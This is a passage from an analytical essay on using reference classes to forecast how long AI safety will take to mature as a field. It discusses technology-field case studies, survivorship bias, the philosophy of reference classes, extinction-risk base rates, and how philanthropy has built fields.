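| All ten, with clean meat starting in 1995 | 80% | 18 years | Cannot be calculated |
| All ten plus ten invented non-starters | 35% | 63 years | 47.2 years |

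The median is stable in the first four rows but rises to 63 years in the last. If *k* non-starters are missing from the original list, the share of fields established by year 26 is 7/(10 + *k*), which falls below one half once *k* reaches 5. The median then jumps from 26 to 63 years because no field in the data became established in between. So five missing non-starters would be enough to make the 19-year median badly misleading as a forecast for a new field.

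Even with 12 unestablished fields out of 20, the method still estimates that every field will be established by year 63, because clean meat is again the only field under observation after year 40 and so receives all the remaining weight. Including more failures makes the estimated path to success slower, but the estimate still reaches 100% as long as the field observed longest is a success.

Including ten fields that collapsed before year 5 would also lower the chance to 35%, but only if the analyst counted them as fields that can no longer succeed. Treating them as censored would leave the original curve unchanged.

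Nobody knows how many fields are missing, so 35% is no better supported than 70%. The 70% figure depends mostly on how many unestablished fields the study included. With one instead of two, it would have been 78%. Even if the ten fields had been a random sample, seven successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93% for the true success rate.

The preference for recent fields may also have made success look faster, through right truncation. Genetic circuits, the quickest field, is the only one of the ten that started after 1990, and the sample contains no field that began in the late 1990s and had still not succeeded by 2021. One field is too few to show how large the effect was.

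How long the successful fields took is better evidence. Seven of the eight became established within 26 years. Forgotten failures would not change that figure, though forgotten successes could, particularly slow ones. Two or three decades still seems a reasonable rough estimate of how long large technology fields take when they succeed.

### What the two unestablished fields lacked

Snodin compared the two unestablished fields as they were in 2020 with the other eight as they were when they became established. The two groups looked fairly similar overall, including in their funding, since all ten fields had received money from funders who accepted a high risk of failure.

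Early prototypes and freedom from pushback by prestigious critics or mainstream scientists were the only factors present in all eight established fields and absent from both of the others. Timing gives some further support to the result for prototypes, which were the only factor to first appear between the field's start and its establishment in all eight.

With 29 factors, some apparent patterns could be coincidences. There are 45 ways to choose two fields from ten, so if exactly two fields lack a factor, the chance that they are the two unestablished ones is 1 in 45. Even if each of the 29 factors were missing from exactly two fields, and the factors were independent, the chance of two or more such matches would be only about 14%. The factors tended to occur together, so this calculation is rough, but Snodin is probably right that chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

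How the researchers found the failed fields is a more serious problem. Snodin warns that they probably knew about these two through the effective altruism, rationalist and futurist communities, overlapping groups with a strong interest in ambitious future technologies. Fields known through these communities may be unusually ambitious and unusually likely to annoy mainstream scientists. A field with a very distant goal will also have trouble building a prototype. The two missing factors might therefore reflect where Snodin and Kinniment looked for failures more than why fields fail.

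The comparison is also uneven because it uses the year of success for the established fields. Critics may give up when a field starts to produce results, in which case success would partly explain the absence of pushback. Snodin's data also suggest that pushback tends to appear as a field makes progress in other ways, perhaps because scientists rarely criticise work they have never heard of. Pushback may still do harm, for example by discouraging students or funders, but both possibilities make it hard to tell how much.

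Muehlhauser's case studies provide only partly independent support. Established scientists also opposed the two slow-growing fields in that collection, but one of them, molecular nanotechnology, appears in both studies. Together, the studies contain only three unestablished fields, all ambitious projects with a futurist following. A better test would include failures with more modest aims, such as a proposed battery or vaccine technology that had working prototypes and no prominent critics but never attracted enough researchers.

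## The problem of choosing a reference class

Even if we had a complete list of technology fields, including the ones that failed, we would still have to decide whether AI safety belongs on it. AI safety studies a danger as well as a technology, and fields that study dangers may grow at a different pace. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome can differ greatly between them.

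### Venn, Reichenbach and Hájek

The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both figures can be true. John Smith is an Englishman with consumption. His chance of benefiting is at most 10% if we class him with English people, but 90% if we class him with people who have consumption.

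The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be English people with consumption in Madeira, if anyone has counted enough of them. Otherwise, the rule gives no way to choose between English people and people with consumption, because neither class contains the other.

A forecaster can also narrow a reference class until it contains only the case being forecast. In *Multitudinous outside views*, the forecaster David Manheim considers how long Kim Jong Un will live. The life expectancy of North Korean men is 68, but Kim's father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82. The most relevant class might be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme and died violently, but Kim is its only member.

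Philosophers have often treated the reference class problem as a flaw in frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency within some class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that versions of the other main theories share it. The classical theory counts equally likely possibilities, so someone has to decide which ones to count. On the logical theory, a probability measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, but Smith's nationality and his illness support opposite claims. On the propensity theory, a probability is a physical tendency of a type of situation, but Smith's journey belongs to many types. Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, still need to say which frequencies a reasonable person's beliefs should follow. They could instead accept any consistent set of beliefs, but Hájek thinks such a theory no longer explains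 why probabilities should guide decisions.

Hájek partly solves the problem by treating every probability as conditional. Smith's chance given that he is English and his chance given that he has consumption are then answers to different questions, so they don't contradict each other. But Hájek concedes that Smith still doesn't know which number to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes the related point that reinterpreting probabilities as degrees of belief does not settle what to believe about one case.

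Insurers can choose reference classes reasonably well because they make thousands of predictions and can check the results. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for such forecasters but can't solve it for an individual case. That limit applies to a forecast about AI safety, which concerns an individual case.

### Reference class forecasting

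Planners have a practical method for individual cases, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first described in 1979. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later developed it for business decisions, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg applied it to transport. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives three steps:

1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison.
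2. Work out the spread of their outcomes.
3. Place the new project within that spread.

Kahneman called a forecast based on a reference class an "outside view", because it ignores the details of the project. Someone taking an "inside view" starts from those details and tries to imagine what will happen.

Kahneman's own example is a team he joined to write a high-school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to take 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had given up, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He also thought their team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway, finished eight years later, and produced a curriculum that schools rarely used.

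Because the expert's answer included the failures, it implied a 60% chance of finishing within ten years, while a list of finished curricula would have implied 100%.

Flyvbjerg's reference class for British road schemes was 172 completed projects. About half went over budget by more than 15%, and a fifth by more than 32%. For rail, the figures were 40% and 57%. The promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism. Reviewers applied the rail figures and concluded that the promoters would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million for an 80% chance.

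*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found generally positive but mixed results. In a study of 420 Turkish public buildings, the method gave the most accurate forecasts before the design stage, but other methods did better once detailed estimates existed. It did not improve cost estimates for a large Danish public project, and a study of Icelandic roads found no clear reason to adopt it because the existing forecasts were good. A 2017 review had found no experimental, statistically validated research on how well the method works outside engineering.

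### Whether research fields qualify

Roads suit this method because governments build many of them with familiar techniques, and their records show what each road cost and when it opened. The historical argument about AI safety needs similar conditions, but each of its premises has a different problem.

Supporting premise 1, that past fields needed about T years, requires a good number of cases with clear end points. Snodin and Kinniment had ten fields, compared with Flyvbjerg's 172 roads, and they considered the dates of establishment the most subjective part of their work. Flyvbjerg's classes leave out unfinished projects too, so if governments tend to cancel the roads with the worst overruns, his corrections may be somewhat too small. But the records of fields are less complete, because a failed field may leave no record at all, whereas a cancelled road at least leaves a file in a government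 office.

Road projects also come with a budget, so a forecaster only needs the reference class to estimate how far off budgets usually are. Two bridges can belong to the same class even if one costs fifty times as much as the other, because both might overrun by 30%. New fields rarely have a credible schedule to correct in this way, so the forecaster has to estimate the whole duration from the class. Those durations vary enormously. For example, genetic circuits took 5 years and clean meat took 63.

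Premise 2 holds only if AI safety resembles past fields in the factors that determined how fast they grew. Engineers have a fair idea of why railway projects overrun more than road projects, but there is no comparable evidence on why some fields grow faster than others.

Premise 3 adds the field's present age to the time remaining, so that age must be measured from the same kind of starting point as T. Flyvbjerg measures overruns against the budget at the time of the decision to build. Alignment research had no such decision, and the forum commenter's estimate of its age has a five-year range.

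Histories of fields therefore fall well short of the standard that makes the method reliable for roads. They might still be better than nothing, but people disagree about whether that is true of reference classes for unprecedented events.

### Unprecedented cases and "reference class tennis"

Flyvbjerg accepts that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that an outside view may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any in the past. But he points out that most projects are new only to the people planning them. For example, a city building its first metro can learn from cities that have already built one.

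The psychological evidence mostly concerns much more ordinary tasks. In one experiment described in *Inside Outside View*, students who pictured how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A control group expected to finish four days before, and both groups finished three days before. In another experiment, people finished a task an average of one day before the deadline, which was also when they said they had finished similar tasks in the past.

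The economist Robin Hanson argues that people thinking about the distant future should look for similar past cases instead of imagining what will happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, replied that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one that suits its own conclusion. One person compares advanced AI to earlier inventions, another compares it to the evolution of human intelligence, and neither can show that their class is the right one.

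Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) makes a related complaint about how people use the phrase. It opens with someone's claim that any attempt to understand a general AI take-off must use the outside view because nobody has seen one. Kokotajlo calls this "exactly backwards", since an outside view would be much more useful if there had been many take-offs to study. Drawing on memories of hundreds of conversations, Kokotajlo lists other things people mean by the phrase, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting claims that sound weird. Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. The other methods may be good, but people give them credit for experiments that did not test them.

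Kokotajlo recommends dropping the phrase "outside view" and naming the specific method instead. A later reviewer of the post found this too drastic, because people also misuse words such as "truth", and asking what someone means is usually enough. Kokotajlo thought the milder advice was sensible but stood by the original recommendation. Either piece of advice would improve the historical argument about AI safety, since the forum commenter who gave the figure of 30 to 40 years didn't name a reference class.

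Yudkowsky went further in a comment on the post. He expected that people who gave up saying "outside view" would say "reference class forecasting" instead and carry on as before. He objected to picking about five past events with the same outcome and then claiming that a sixth must have it too. He proposed the rule that an argument is only an analogy if the new case differs from the past examples more than they differ from each other.

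This is a good rule, but a very mixed class satisfies it easily. Fusion power and clean meat have so little in common that AI safety may differ from either no more than they differ from each other. Such a mixed class will give a wide range of durations, as Snodin's does. AI safety might still fail the rule in one respect, because work in all ten of Snodin's fields is meant to make something new possible, while AI safety work is largely meant to prevent harm.

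A forecaster who refuses every comparison is left with intuition and theories about the case at hand, which can also mislead. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post gave an example. Some people had argued that because AI had just reached insect-level intelligence, at about the time computers reached an insect's computing power, human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power. But Hans Moravec had already said in about 1990 that AI had recently reached insect level, and Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that it had done so in the 1970s. Anyone who knew of these earlier claims would have trusted the new one less.

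The objections to using reference classes are weaker for the growth of AI safety as a field than for the effects of advanced AI. Researchers have often gathered around a new problem, argued about its foundations, trained students and looked for money, whereas no superintelligence has ever taken power. The objections would become stronger if AI systems did most of the field's research, because no earlier field had that kind of help.

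### Freitas-Groff's classes for AI catastrophe

Comparing many reference classes for one question can show how much the choice matters. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects a long list of them for the chance that superhuman AI will cause human extinction. The table gives the estimates for a 50-year period, with the weighted average for each class.

| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Average |
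|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction, given that none has caused it so far | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
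| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff gives reasons for and against each class. None of the classes is absurd, although comparing AI to a recalled car seems weak.

The choice of class matters just as much within a single row, even though the facts about the extinctions stay the same. About half of all large animal species died out after humans arrived. If the class is humans, the share is 50%. If it is great apes, the average falls to 6.25%, because only one of the eight species caused extinctions on that scale. For all 450 or so primate species, the average is 0.11%.

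The estimate from past inventions depends heavily on how many of them one considers threatening. Freitas-Groff starts with a standard assumption about an unknown rate, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(*n* + 1), which is 4.5% for ten inventions and 0.6% for eighty. The estimate also has an extreme survivorship bias, because nobody would be alive to record an invention that had killed everyone.

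Freitas-Groff finds the charge of reference class tennis informative but not very damaging. Some classes are more plausible than others, and listing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For instance, people who worry most about AI tend to need the comparison with humans and other animals. Freitas-Groff also concludes from the whole range that the risk is not negligible and that most of the classes do not support odds of extinction above one half.

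Estimates of how long fields take to build vary far less, but a difference of a decade or two can change the historical argument's conclusion.

### Tests for a class of fields

A forecaster should choose the reference class before looking at the outcomes. Someone who already knew how long Snodin's eight successful fields took to become established could pick three that averaged 12 years, or three that averaged 38. Using the forum commenter's estimate of alignment's age, the first choice would imply that the field is already about old enough to be established, and the second that it needs another 23 to 28 years. The forecaster could easily find a respectable reason for either choice afterwards.

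Forecasters can't forget what they already know about how famous fields turned out. But they could write down a rule for which fields to include and let someone else apply it, ideally someone who doesn't care whether the forecast for AI safety comes out fast or slow.

The rule should also include failed fields, so it cannot require a field to have a textbook or a university department. "Every subject that held at least two international workshops between 1970 and 1990" would be a clumsy rule, but it would include some fields that later collapsed.

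Members of the class should resemble AI safety in whatever determines how fast they grow, which may have little to do with subject matter. These causes could include funding, planning, the time an experiment takes and the years newcomers need to train. The choice of class therefore depends partly on a theory of what makes fields grow. Manheim makes a similar point about forecasting in general, that reference classes depend on models of the world. In *Multitudinous outside views*, he uses the price of Tesla shares as an example. They had traded between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, but the price was $1,800 when he wrote. Past prices were therefore a poor guide, and he thought it better to look at how much traders expected the price to move.

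Choosing a reference class is somewhat circular, because it requires some knowledge of what makes fields grow, and a forecaster who fully understood that would not need a reference class. But rough knowledge is enough to rule out bad comparisons, just as an insurer can sensibly group drivers by age without a complete theory of car accidents.

Finally, the class needs to be large enough for the question being asked. Each randomly chosen case has an even chance of falling below the true median, so with eight cases there is only about a 7% chance that seven or more fall on the same side of it. If Snodin's eight successes were a random sample, one could therefore be about 93% confident that the median for all successful technology fields is between the second-shortest and second-longest times, 16 and 26 years. Eight cases are thus quite informative about how long a typical success takes, although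 ten fields were far too few to estimate the odds of success precisely. The bigger problem is that the sample was not random, and adding more fields from the same sources would not fix that.

### Similarity and sample size

Requiring closer similarity leaves fewer cases. Suppose the true average for a class differs by *b* years from the true average for fields like AI safety. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the times within the class, and *n* the number of randomly chosen cases. The typical error in the estimated average is

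√(b² + s²/n).

The term b² comes from dissimilarity, and s²/n from having few cases. In a made-up example, a broad class of 40 fields has *b* = 8 and *s* = 16. Its typical error is 8.4 years, nearly all of it from dissimilarity, so doubling the number of fields would hardly reduce it. A narrower class of four fields with *b* = 2 and *s* = 12 has a typical error of 6.3 years. With only two fields and the same *b* and *s*, the narrower class's error rises to 8.7 years, slightly more than the broad class's.

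A forecaster can estimate *s* from the data but not *b*, because nobody knows the true average for fields like AI safety. People who prefer narrow classes are assuming that *b* is large for the broad class.

Engineers face the same trade-off. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which forecasts became more accurate when the researchers matched projects on more properties, but less reliable as the number of matching projects fell. Another study found that reference classes beat two rival methods only when the past projects were sufficiently similar to the new one. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so a close match is impossible. Some researchers therefore recommend comparing fusion plants with other kinds of projects that are similarly novel and complex, because they think these properties drive costs.

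A compromise is to keep the broad class but give more weight to the closest cases. Lovallo and two colleagues found in an experiment that this produced better forecasts than regression models. But unequal weights reduce the effective number of cases, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If quantum computing gets ten times the weight of each of nine other fields, the ten fields count as only about 3.3 equally weighted ones, and the argument is mostly an analogy with quantum computing.

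### Averaging over several classes

When several classes seem reasonable, an obvious response is to average their estimates, but the choice of averaging formula can matter as much as the choice of class. Freitas-Groff's arithmetic average across all the classes is about 4%, while the geometric average is about 0.03%. The geometric average multiplies the odds and takes a root, so very small estimates lower it much more. For two estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic average is 5% and the geometric average is about 0.1%.

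When estimating how long a field will take to mature, averaging probabilities across reference classes is usually better than averaging durations. If the estimate from one class is 10 years and the estimate from another is 40, the average of 25 years may not describe any field in either class. But if fields in one class have a 70% chance of maturing before advanced AI arrives and fields in the other have a 10% chance, weighting the classes equally gives 40%, which is a sensible estimate when we are unsure which class applies.

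The choice of weights also needs justification. Freitas-Groff starts with equal weights and reduces them for classes that largely repeat each other, so that no one can triple a class's influence by listing it under three names. Freitas-Groff then gives the most weight to the comparison with newly dominant species, followed by the other alleged threats, because these seem the most informative, and acknowledges that this step is a matter of judgement.

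Giving every reference class equal weight isn't neutral, because the result depends on which classes the forecaster thought of, and the number of possible classes has no clear limit. A commenter on Manheim's essay suggests that forecasters should widen their uncertainty for this reason, though nobody in the discussion could say by how much.

Reference classes should also count for less as evidence about the case itself accumulates, as they did for the Turkish buildings once detailed estimates existed. One way to do this is to start with an estimate from the class and update it with that evidence. In a simulation reported by Cantarelli and colleagues, this combination had smaller errors than either the class or a model of the specific project alone. For AI safety, the evidence could include whether researchers increasingly agree on methods, or whether developers use their results.

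A donor may not need precise weights for each reference class. Suppose the donor would fund AI safety only if the field had at least a 30% chance of maturing in time, and the chance is 70% based on one class and 10% based on another. The weighted average reaches 30% when the more hopeful class gets a weight of one third, so the donor only has to decide whether that class deserves at least that much weight.

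## Engineered or organic, funded or grassroots

A donor choosing between a hopeful reference class and a gloomy one is often comparing engineered fields with organic ones. In an engineered field, identifiable people or bodies planned and pushed for its growth, with wartime programmes as the extreme case. An organic field grew from researchers' own interests, without a plan for the field as a whole. Who planned a field is a separate question from who paid for it, although people tend to assume that engineered fields have rich backers and organic ones get by on little. For example, a science agency can spend millions on whatever good physics proposals arrive without planning any field, and a campaign group funded by small donations can plan years ahead.

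The planner and the payer can also be different people. Henry Manne planned the programmes that spread law and economics through American law schools, and then had to find donors for them. Muehlhauser's case studies for Open Philanthropy describe much of the money Manne raised as passive, meaning roughly that donors backed his proposals without a strategy of their own. The John M. Olin Foundation took a more active role, but well after Manne had begun planning. It learned about the subject from him, read up on it, became its largest funder for decades and coordinated its grants with those of other foundations.

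### Cases in the four combinations

| | A few large funders | Many small donors |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly planned | American geriatrics (from the early 1980s); the conservative legal movement (from 1980) | American campaigns for farm animals (from the 1990s) |
| Mostly unplanned | Quantum computing (until 1994); bioethics (from the 1960s) | American environmentalism (1960s and 1970s) |

Geriatrics, the medical care of old people, is the clearest case of a large funder with a plan. In the early 1980s the John A. Hartford Foundation decided that the specialty was too small for a country whose baby boomers were ageing, and dropped most of its other work to build it up. It paid for centres, doctoral students, research and retraining. It also worked with grantees to get geriatric questions into medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject. By 2012 it had made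 560 grants worth $451 million. Muehlhauser has little doubt that American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without the foundation. But the foundation did not start the field, which already had journals, textbooks and professional societies.

The conservative legal movement was funded before it had a good plan. Donors spent millions of dollars on a first generation of public-interest law firms, which worked region by region and depended on local businessmen, who tended to abandon free-market principles when a regulation helped their own companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticised nearly all of this, and by the 1990s many conservative foundations had moved their money to groups that followed his advice. The second generation of firms, which included the Center for Individual Rights (1989) and the Institute for Justice (1991), did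 much better.

Both generations had generous donors, so this comparison is better evidence for the value of a good plan than of money. The comparison is imperfect because the later firms could also learn from the earlier ones' mistakes. Teles, the movement's historian, also warns against expecting too much from grand plans. He thinks the successful donors funded a range of efforts and changed course when something failed.

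Bioethics is harder to place. From the 1960s onwards, new treatments such as heart transplants, and later scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, raised questions that most American doctors did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up without anyone organising them. Foundations then paid for institutes, including the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Muehlhauser puts the total at $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, but he could not tell from his reading whether the donors had a strategy or mostly answered requests. If they had one, bioethics belongs in the top row.

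Bioethics spread quickly, however one classifies it. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of medical schools did. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, attributes the field's rise to a vacuum. The American Medical Association had left ethics to each doctor's conscience, so courts and officials who wanted advice had to look elsewhere. European doctors had the same new technologies, but their professional bodies kept control of the subject, and bioethicists there remained second-tier authorities. This comparison suggests that the vacuum mattered a great deal, but it doesn't hold funding constant, so it can't show how much the money mattered.

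Animal advocacy has mostly relied on members and small donors, though some of its campaigns were carefully planned. In 2008 the Humane Society of the United States helped win a ballot measure in California against small crates for pigs and calves. It then announced similar measures in Michigan, Colorado and Ohio, and in each state the farming industry accepted new restrictions without a vote. Environmentalism was less planned. The first Earth Day, in 1970, involved about 20 million people at some 12,000 local events, and major philanthropists seem to have supported very few of them. But foundations gave early money to nearly every environmental organisation of the period, so the movement relied on small donors only in comparison with a field like geriatrics.

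Both examples in the right-hand column are advocacy movements. Volunteers can run a local Earth Day event, but a research field needs money to pay people for years while they train and their work produces nothing useful. A forecaster will therefore have trouble finding enough grassroots research fields to form a reference class, and may end up comparing research fields with movements while believing that the comparison is between funded and unfunded fields.

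Fields can also move between rows. Until 1994, quantum computing was a small theoretical subject that relied on general funding for basic science, which puts it in the unplanned row. After Shor's algorithm, the US government became interested, and the field moved to a higher row. A forecaster therefore has to say which years of a field's history the label covers.

### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

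Molecular biology explains living things by the structure and behaviour of their molecules. If the usual story about it is right, it is excellent evidence that a field can be engineered. In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation hired the mathematician Warren Weaver to run its science programme. The Rockefeller Archive Center quotes Weaver asking why people seemed to know so much more about atoms than about men. From 1933 he paid researchers to bring the precise instruments of physics and chemistry into biology, and in 1938 he coined the name "molecular biology". James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA 15 years later.

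Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with rooting the new science "almost singlehandedly". A forum post recommending *A Report on Scientific Branch Creation* similarly claims that Weaver "basically created" the field. The post also mentions that scientists who moved into molecular biology in the mid-1940s still considered it a gamble. This counts in the foundation's favour, because it had already been funding such work for more than ten years.

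In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged this story. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) recounts the dispute. Abir-Am accepted that the foundation was one of biology's steadiest funders between 1930 and 1960, and that it sped up the study of life at the molecular level. But she argued that it had mainly helped physicists colonise biology with their techniques, and that this did not make it important to the emergence of molecular biology as a discipline in the 1960s. By then governments had largely replaced private foundations as the main funders of research.

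Four historians published replies in 1984. One of them, Edward Yoxen, doubted that the transfer of techniques was central to the programme. In earlier work he had described the foundation as selecting problems, experimental systems and methods, and so changing what biologists accepted as an explanation. Another, John Fuerst, argued that physics had supplied the field's problems as well as its tools. If they are right, the foundation influenced the content of the new science as well as its equipment. Abir-Am answered that Yoxen and Fuerst had mistaken the officers' philosophical outlook for the policy they carried out, which was to pay for techniques.

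Robert Olby, who wrote one of the replies, was still unpersuaded six years later. In *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, Olby (1990) accepts that physicists and biologists struggled for status, but is not convinced that the physicists' instruments arrived without biological ideas. He also points out that most of the field's founders had not trained as physicists. Jacques Monod, François Jacob and Watson were biologists, and Max Perutz was a chemist.

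Part of this disagreement is about the end point. Olby distinguishes the broad programme of the 1930s, which Weaver named, from a narrower field that grew up around DNA after 1953. The foundation has a strong claim to have helped the broad programme, much of which even Abir-Am grants, but a weaker claim to have helped the narrower field. Olby also doubts that molecular biology ever became a discipline in the full sense, since it had no societies or international congresses of its own, and the idea for the *Journal of Molecular Biology* (1959) came from a publisher. Counting from 1933, the field took 20 years if the end point is the structure of DNA and 26 if it is the journal.

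García Deister describes a case that bears directly on what a funder can plan. In 1961 Jacob and Monod, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, explained how a bacterium switches a group of genes on and off. The chemist Linus Pauling did not list gene regulation among the great problems of biology when he asked the foundation in 1945 to support a 15-year, $6 million plan, though historians often describe it as one of the fundamental problems the foundation had set out to solve. Jacob and Monod worked on different floors, Jacob on viruses that lie dormant in bacteria and Monod on how bacteria digest sugar. They did not realise until the late 1950s that their results might reflect the same process.

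The foundation did help Monod by supplying equipment in the mid-1950s. It could plan for better instruments and capable people to use them, even though nobody planned the question that made those instruments famous. Molecular biology therefore falls somewhere between the two rows of the table, and it counts as engineered only if planning the tools and the people is enough.

### Whether funded fields grow faster

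Comparing funded fields with unfunded ones can mislead, because donors do not choose fields at random. In *Ideas in Philanthropic Field Building*, Hirschhorn and Gilmore (2004) advise foundation staff to look for ideas that are starting to spread and to avoid ideas in decline. They consider it a good sign when many people already support a practice with their own time and money, as parents did with home schooling. A donor who follows this advice will tend to fund fields that were about to grow anyway.

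Other donors look for fields that are stuck. The Hartford Foundation chose geriatrics because the field was too small, and Hirschhorn and Gilmore also discuss what might help a dormant idea grow. Choosing such fields will make funding look less effective than it is.

Either error can be large. In an invented example, half of all young fields are ready to grow and would mature in 15 years without a donor, while the other half are stuck and would take 35. Donor funding shortens the time by five years for any field.

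- If donors fund only the ready fields, funded fields take 10 years and unfunded ones 35, so money seems to save 25 years.
- If donors fund only the stuck fields, funded fields take 30 years and unfunded ones 15, so money seems to add 15 years.

More generally, if donors fund half of all fields and a share *x* of the funded ones are stuck, money seems to save 25 − 40*x* years. This gives the right answer of five years only when *x* is one half. When *x* is 62.5%, money seems to save no time.

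A list of funded fields also leaves out those that collapsed before a donor noticed them, so funded fields will look more durable even if the money did nothing. Foundations have more reason to publish a history of their part in molecular biology than of a programme that led nowhere, which further raises the apparent success rate. Muehlhauser mentions that some of Hartford's grants had disappointing results, but they appear in the history of geriatrics, a field that grew overall.

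What happens after a donor leaves can be more informative. The Dutch government was a major funder of clean meat for many years and had cut its support by 2010. Snodin thought the field could still have faded into obscurity at that point, but it had about 30 laboratories by 2012, and Snodin and Kinniment judged it established by 2013. RNA vaccines also survived a long period when funders thought the subject was a dead end. These cases show that a field can survive losing support, but not how often this happens, because fields that died when the money stopped are very unlikely to be in a study of this kind.

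### Money in the ten-field study

The ten technology fields are more useful here than the philanthropic histories, because they include two that never became established. One of the 29 factors was "risk tolerant funding", which meant at least $1 million a year in 1990 prices (about $2 million in 2021) from sources that accepted a real chance of failure. All eight established fields had this funding before they became established, but the other two also had it for a decade or more. Someone who studied only the eight successes might have concluded that funding was the main reason they succeeded.

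Snodin reasonably concludes from two failures that such funding is not sufficient, since one counterexample would be enough to show this. But the threshold is low. It would pay for a few small research groups, so these failures do not rule out that $50 million a year would have made a difference.

The eight successes are weaker evidence about whether money is necessary. Snodin warns that steady funding is present almost by definition, because a field needs it to count as established. In some fields, more than ten years passed between the first steady funding and establishment, so a donor who gives up after five years could be leaving a field that is developing normally.

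The order of events also does little to show whether funding led to progress. Risk-tolerant funding tended to appear at about the same time as practical designs, practical work and early prototypes. If funding had usually come first, that would be some evidence that it led to the progress, but Snodin found that the order varied from field to field. Funding may lead to progress, progress may attract funding, and both may result from something else, such as a new laboratory technique.

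We can also group the ten fields by who pushed for them. Snodin and Kinniment thought that military or other strategic concerns helped start AI, fusion power and quantum computing. In clean meat, DNA nanotechnology and perhaps RNA vaccines, they credited individuals who persisted for many years with little support. The other two established fields, genetic circuits and solid-state batteries, fit neither description well.

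Three of the eight times to establishment are easy to match to their fields. Genetic circuits took 5 years and clean meat took 63. DNA nanotechnology took 19, counting from 1982, when the chemist Ned Seeman proposed building lattices out of DNA, to 2001. The other five fields took 16, 16, 17, 26 and 26 years, in some order. These times are enough to put limits on the average for each group.

| Group | Times in years | Average |
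|---|---|---|
| Strategic backing: AI, fusion power, quantum computing | Three of 16, 16, 17, 26 and 26 | 16 to 23 |
| Lone champions: clean meat, DNA nanotechnology, RNA vaccines | 63, 19, and one of 16, 17 or 26 | 33 to 36 |
| The same champions, with clean meat starting in 1995 | 18, 19, and one of 16, 17 or 26 | 18 to 21 |

The apparent 10-to-20-year advantage of strategic backing depends entirely on dating clean meat from the 1950s. If it is dated from about 1995 instead, the fields led by champions could have developed up to five years faster or up to five years slower than the strategically backed ones, depending on which development time is used for RNA vaccines.

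The end dates also favour the strategic group, because the ones for quantum computing and fusion are dates of government announcements. A field that governments want will reach such an end point sooner, whether or not its researchers progress faster.

The two unestablished fields also had champions, Eric Drexler and Aubrey de Grey. With these included, three of the five fields with lone champions became established, compared with all three strategic ones. This difference is weak evidence for strategic backing, because if two failures fell at random among these eight fields, both would be in the champions' group 36% of the time. Governments may also have picked fields that looked promising and left the doubtful ones to determined individuals. The ten fields therefore give forecasters little reason to expect a state-backed field to develop on a different timescale from one with a determined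 founder.

### Where AI safety fits

AI safety began with little planning or money. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in about 2000, and his writing, including a long work of *Harry Potter* fan fiction, attracted many later researchers. According to Transformer, most academics dismissed the subject until quite recently. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says they considered it "very fringe". Up to about 2014 the field had only a handful of institutes and very few grants, so for that period it belongs near the organic end.

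It has since become one of the more deliberately built fields on record. Open Philanthropy began funding it in 2015, and field-building is now the largest category of grants. Donors pay for fellowships, courses, student groups and conferences, much as Manne and the Hartford Foundation did. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's.

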